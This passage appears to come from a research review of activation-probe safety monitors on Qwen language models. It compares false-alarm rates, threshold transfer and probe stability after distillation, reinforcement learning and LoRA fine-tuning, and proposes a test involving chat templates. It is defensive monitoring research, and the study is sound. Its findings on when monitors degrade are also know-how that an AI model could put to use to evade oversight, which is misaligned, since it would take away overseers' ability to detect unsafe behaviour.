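| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 29% | 0% |

A developer who tested only on toxic requests and everyday instructions would have seen AUCs of 0.944 to 0.998. Replacing the everyday instructions with the alarming but harmless requests lowered the AUCs to between 0.669 and 0.840. Some of the apparent false alarms may be matters of opinion, since the labels come from OR-Bench's automated moderation, but this is unlikely to explain a false-alarm rate of around a third.

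The thresholds also transferred badly. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming but harmless requests, although the AUC had hardly fallen anywhere. The scores had probably risen for both toxic and harmless requests, as in the updates that Shire and Kim studied.

A threshold set on XSTest had the opposite problem. It caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe questions but only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic requests. Tsatsos had trained these probes on all of XSTest, and probes tend to give their training examples more extreme scores than new ones. A threshold set on held-out questions might therefore have done better.

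### Before and after reinforcement learning

Tsatsos left models trained only by reinforcement learning out of the main study because the ones he tried had barely changed. In a preliminary run, the activations for the same question before and after training had an average cosine of at least 0.9998, compared with between 0.79 and 0.96 for the distilled models. The safety directions before and after training had a cosine of at least 0.999. The base probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.002, but because the models changed so little, this is weak evidence about whether a probe would still work after a larger change.

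*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a very different result for Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. Nabi compared it with a public version trained on school mathematics problems with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. In each model, Nabi found directions separating 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions of similar length. The average cosine between the directions before and after training was only 0.45, or about 63 degrees, and it fell to 0.17 in some middle layers.

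Separate probes trained on each version still had an AUC of 1.00, so the distinction remained readable. Nabi did not apply the old direction to the new model, where it might still work quite well. If the two kinds of question are six standard deviations apart, the round-cloud formula gives an AUC of about 0.97 for a direction with a cosine of 0.45. The task was also easy, since a classifier using only the words had an AUC of 0.99. Nabi had no control directions, so it's unclear whether this direction moved more than others.

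The two sets of models differ in size, in the problems they were trained on and probably in how much training changed their weights. Nabi also used a custom implementation of the original model and a checkpoint that someone else had trained, so differences in code or starting weights may have contributed. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the shortcut direction had a cosine of at least 0.99 after reinforcement learning, which is closer to what Tsatsos found. Knowing only that a model was trained with reinforcement learning is evidently not enough to predict how far a direction will move.

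### Why LoRA did more damage

The studies by Tsatsos and Duan differ in several ways besides how the models were modified, which may explain why a probe can survive distillation on 800,000 samples yet be broken by a small adapter.

| | Tsatsos | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base model | Chat model |
| Training that followed | Distillation or full chat training | LoRA or QLoRA adapters |
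| Activation used | Average over the last eight tokens | Last token |
| Prompt format | Raw text | Chat format |
| Layers | Chosen for accuracy on the training groups | Six fixed layers |
| Concepts | XSTest and OR-Bench requests | XSTest, harmfulness, privacy and high stakes |

The choice of concept explains part of the disagreement. The XSTest monitor was the most stable of the four in Duan's study, and most of the frequent failures came from the privacy and harmfulness monitors. In the three updates Duan used to test realignment, the XSTest probes' median AUC fell by only 0.001 to 0.010, consistent with the small changes Tsatsos found.

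XSTest probes are not always stable. Bakker and Louizos found that their XSTest probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUC on Qwen2.5 3B after refusal training. The losses on the 7B model were smaller, but still larger than any average loss Tsatsos found on XSTest.

Some of the apparent stability in Duan's study also comes from the AUC scale, which compresses differences near its ceiling of 1. The XSTest probes started at a median of 0.993. Under the bell-curve formula, a probe at that level has to lose about 35% of its separation before its AUC falls by 0.05, while a privacy probe starting at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. By the same formula, Duan's median changes imply that XSTest probes kept about 92% of their separation, harmfulness and high-stakes probes about 88%, and privacy probes about 69%. So privacy stands out, but the other three concepts differ much less than their rates of big drops suggest.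 This can't explain the stability Tsatsos found, because his probes started well below the ceiling.

Of the other differences, only the choice of layer has been tested fairly directly. Tsatsos measured how well the difference in means transferred at every layer and found a loss of at most 0.030. Duan found losses across most of the measured depths after LoRA, so the choice of layer seems to explain little of the disagreement. A single faulty adapter doesn't explain it either, since three versions of Duan's safety adapter trained with different random seeds gave similar losses.

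The content of the training may matter more than the amount. Duan's harmfulness probes lost only 0.017 after privacy training, and most of their failures followed safety training. Bakker and Louizos also found large losses after refusal training. Tsatsos's results fit less well, because the probes still worked on chat models, whose training usually includes refusals too.

Nobody has tested whether averaging over tokens or leaving out the chat template protects a probe, but either might. Zhao and colleagues found that the last token of the chat template mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse, so training on refusals could change the activations at that token more than those at the words of the request.

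The missing test matters because users normally reach a chat model through its template, which Tsatsos left out. It would also take little work, since a researcher could run the XSTest questions through Duan's existing adapters, with and without the template, and compare a last-token probe with an eight-token average in each case. If the probes failed only at the last token of the template, developers could make their monitors more durable by applying the probes to the words of the request instead.
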